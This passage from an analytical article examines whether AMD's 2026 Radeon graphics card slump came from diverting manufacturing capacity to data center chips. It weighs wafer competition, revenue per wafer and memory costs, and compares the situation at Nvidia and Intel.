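AMD's product range may also have been a problem. Peddie said that sales of high-end cards "spiked as prices increased". AMD's fastest card, the RX 9070 XT, competes with the middle of Nvidia's range, so AMD had nothing to offer people who wanted to buy the most powerful card before its price rose. Buyers with less money were more likely to want a Radeon, and memory costs had raised the price of cheaper cards by a larger percentage.

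Su's account may therefore be right about Radeon's customers, even though it was wrong about the overall market. AMD doesn't publish graphics revenue, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed.

### What gaming and data center chips compete for

The rival explanation, which TechSpot gave in August, is that AMD's gaming business is "paying the price" for its data center business. If both businesses need something in fixed supply, AMD would earn more by giving it to the data center business. The article offered no evidence about supply, but that incentive makes the idea worth testing.

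TSMC makes chips on several generations of manufacturing process, which it names in nanometers. A smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors, though the numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip. AMD designs each chip for a specific process, so it can't make a 2-nanometer chip from a spare 4-nanometer wafer.

| Resource | Radeon RX 9000 | Data center products that need it |
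|---|---|---|
| 4-nanometer wafers | Yes | Turin models with standard cores |
| 3-nanometer wafers | No | Turin models with the most cores, MI350 series |
| 2-nanometer wafers | No | Venice, MI455X |
| Advanced packaging | No | Instinct |
| HBM | No | Instinct |
| DRAM production | Yes, for GDDR | Almost everything |
| Graphics engineers | Yes | Instinct |

Advanced packaging joins an accelerator's chips and HBM on a shared base, and it has been one of the main limits on accelerator production. A Radeon card needs neither HBM nor this kind of packaging, so ending Radeon production would not give AMD more of either for Instinct.

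Radeon competes for wafers mainly with EPYC. Turin and Genoa produced AMD's server growth in the second quarter, and Genoa's cores come from the closely related 5-nanometer process. AMD described its server supply as tight in May, so it had the most reason to move wafers away from Radeon that spring. The overlap will shrink as customers switch to Venice, but it won't disappear, because TSMC can convert some 5-nanometer production lines to 3-nanometer work, where demand from AI is strong.

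Console chips have even less in common with data center chips. TSMC makes the main PlayStation 5 and Xbox chips on older 6- and 7-nanometer processes. EPYC processors contain a 6-nanometer chip that handles memory and other connections, but their cores and the computing parts of Instinct use newer processes. Since most of the fall in gaming revenue came from console chips, competition for wafers could explain only a small part of the 31% drop, even if AMD did divert wafers from Radeon.

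Engineers are the slowest resource to move. In 2024 AMD said it would merge its separate gaming and data center graphics designs and aim its next Radeon cards at a larger market instead of competing for the fastest card. A new graphics chip takes several years to develop, so moving any engineers to AI work in 2023 would have affected the cards AMD could sell in 2026. If AI did displace gaming products, this seems to me a more plausible explanation than a sudden cut in wafers, but AMD gave market share as its reason for leaving the high end.

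The lack of a new generation in 2026 is weaker evidence, because AMD wasn't due to launch one. Its last three generations arrived in November 2020, December 2022 and March 2025, 25 and 27 months apart. A similar gap would put the next launch between April and June 2027. A much later launch would make displacement more plausible, though AMD might also wait for cheaper memory.

### Revenue per wafer

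A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive is. TSMC's wafers are 300 millimeters across, and some chips at the edge are incomplete. For a chip with an area of *A* square millimeters, a common approximation is:

chips per wafer = π × 150² ÷ *A* − π × 300 ÷ √(2*A*)

The chip in the RX 9070 XT measures about 357 square millimeters, so one wafer holds:

198 − 35 = 163 chips

If AMD can sell 90% of them, including partly faulty ones used in the cheaper RX 9070, that leaves 146. The table compares this with a server processor and an accelerator, using Sharma's average prices for the second quarter. It assumes that AMD receives $250 for the Radeon chip without memory, that an average Turin processor contains six core chips, and that the MI355X has eight computing chips of about 115 square millimeters each. The calculation excludes the MI355X's HBM, assumed to be worth $5,000.

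| | RX 9070 XT | Average Turin | MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4-nanometer | 4-nanometer | 3-nanometer |
| Products per wafer | 146 | 146 | 62 |
| Revenue per product | $250 | $1,547 | about $13,600 |
| Revenue per wafer | about $37,000 | about $226,000 | about $840,000 |

A wafer of EPYC server chips brings in about six times as much revenue as a wafer of Radeon chips. If the average server processor had twelve core chips instead of six, the wafer would still bring in three times as much. A wafer of Instinct accelerator chips brings in far more than either, but it uses a different process, so AMD can't choose directly between an Instinct wafer and a Radeon wafer. These figures are revenue, not profit, and EPYC and Instinct also need other chips and more expensive packages.

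AMD would therefore have favored EPYC if it was short of 4-nanometer wafers. But the revenue it could have gained this way was small compared with the growth of its data center business. If AMD had made 250,000 fewer Radeon chips in the quarter, half for the RX 9070 series and half of the smaller type in the RX 9060 XT, it would have freed about 1,300 wafers, enough for 190,000 server processors worth about $290 million. Data Center revenue rose by $3,478 million, so even this large cut would account for only 8% of the increase.

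AMD's PC business also makes a wafer shortage seem unlikely. AMD shipped 34% more PC processors than a year earlier, and most of its newer laptop chips use the 4-nanometer process too. A typical laptop chip measures around 230 square millimeters, so a wafer yields roughly 240 of them. At an assumed $130 each, that is about $31,000 in revenue per wafer, slightly less than Radeon chips bring in. If AMD had been rationing these wafers for EPYC, it would probably not have increased laptop chip shipments so quickly.

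### Signs of a Radeon shortage

When demand weakens, sellers end up with unsold stock and cut prices. Radeon prices were rising in 2026, and rising prices combined with falling sales normally indicate that supply has become scarcer or more expensive. We can't tell from this whether the graphics chip or the memory was scarce.

A memory shortage fits the details better than a wafer shortage. Supply-chain reports linked the price rises to memory, and the first cards mentioned, in August, were the cheaper ones, where memory is a larger part of the cost. In October AMD reportedly did not include the RX 9070 XT, which uses its largest gaming chip, in the price rises. If wafers had been the problem, AMD would have had little reason to exempt that card.

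Olšan wrote that in the months before October, Radeon cards had been much better value than Nvidia cards of similar speed. If AMD had been short of chips, it could have charged more and still sold every card. The lower prices suggest that it had enough chips, at least until the autumn.

AMD's statements agree with this, since Su and Hu cited consoles, component costs and demand but no shortage of Radeon chips. But Su and Hu have a reason to avoid saying that AMD neglects gamers. Reports from board makers would be better evidence, and those about AMD mostly concern price rises, not missing chips. Peddie (2026), in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*, blamed limited supply for the first quarter, but he described the whole market and named memory as a cause.

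AI demand hurt Radeon by making memory expensive. In November, TechSpot wrote that the AI boom behind AMD's success was "hurting its gaming customers", which was more accurate than its August account. But Radeon would have been hurt even if AMD had never sold a server chip, because Nvidia and the cloud companies would still have been buying the memory.

A shortage at AMD is more plausible in the autumn. Nvidia cards had become hard to get, which should have helped AMD, yet its estimated shipments stayed at about a million. Its share rose by 0.65 percentage points only because the market shrank. Either buyers who couldn't get an Nvidia card didn't want a Radeon at the new prices, or AMD couldn't supply many more.

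### Nvidia's gaming cards

Nvidia supplies around nine of every ten desktop graphics cards, so most changes in the market come from changes at Nvidia. It shipped chips for about 11.2 million cards in the second quarter of 2026 and about 10 million in the third, a drop that accounts for almost the entire fall in the market.

There are clear signs that Nvidia's supply was limited by then. In early November, TechSpot carried a report that board makers in China were running out of RTX 50 series chips and that distributors were pushing the much older RTX 3060 instead. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* (2026) said Nvidia's cards were in extremely short supply and suggested that AMD gained share because of it. It also cited reports that Nvidia had cut RTX 50 supplies and might delay the series' successor.

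Peddie called the third-quarter fall a demand problem, but if Nvidia was delivering fewer chips than board makers wanted, limited supply caused part of the fall. Peddie also listed tighter GPU supply as a cause, along with high prices, early buying and a lack of new products.

It is more plausible that AI chips are taking manufacturing capacity from gaming chips at Nvidia than at AMD. Nvidia's RTX 50 series and Blackwell accelerators both use versions of TSMC's 4-nanometer process, so the company can choose to make AI chips, which sell for far more, instead of gaming chips. Nvidia's newer gaming cards also use GDDR7 memory, while AMD's RX 9000 series uses the older GDDR6, so the two companies may not face the same memory shortages.

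Neither Nvidia's nor AMD's gaming revenue is a clean measure of graphics card sales, because both include console chips. Nvidia's gaming revenue was about $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025 and $3.7 billion in the next. AMD's also fell around the turn of the year, to $843 million, but most of that drop came from console chips. PC Gamer noted that some observers had used these revenues to question whether AMD's share of card shipments was really so small, but that chips for Nintendo's Switch in Nvidia's total muddle the comparison.

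### Intel's PC and server chips

Intel has acknowledged making the choice that critics suspect AMD of making. In October 2025, its finance chief, David Zinsner, told analysts that Intel was giving server chips priority over entry-level PC chips because it didn't have enough manufacturing capacity for both. Intel makes many of its processors in its own factories, and some of its server and PC chips use the same production lines.

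The effects were visible in the PC market. Desktop processor shipments fell more than 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and AMD's share rose to nearly 35% while Intel struggled to keep up with demand, according to TechRadar's *AMD quietly grabs record share in servers and laptops*. If AMD had been holding back Radeon chips in the same way, board makers would probably have complained of missing orders and Nvidia would probably have picked up the sales, but Nvidia's share fell slightly that quarter.

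Intel recovered much of its lost ground in the third quarter, when its share of desktop processors rose by five points to 70.1% and AMD's fell to 29.9%, according to Schräer (2026), in *Desktop-CPUs*. Mercury Research, which compiled the figures, suspects that weaker demand for laptops allowed Intel to move capacity to desktop chips. Server processor shipments kept growing, reaching 8.13 million that quarter, while PC processor shipments were 6.5% lower than a year earlier, according to Peddie (2026), in *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined*.

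Expensive graphics cards may partly explain AMD's loss in desktops. Schräer noted that AMD depends more than Intel on gaming PCs, and someone who puts off buying a $700 graphics card often puts off buying the rest of the computer too. High card prices may therefore also have reduced Ryzen sales, which AMD counts as Client revenue rather than gaming revenue.
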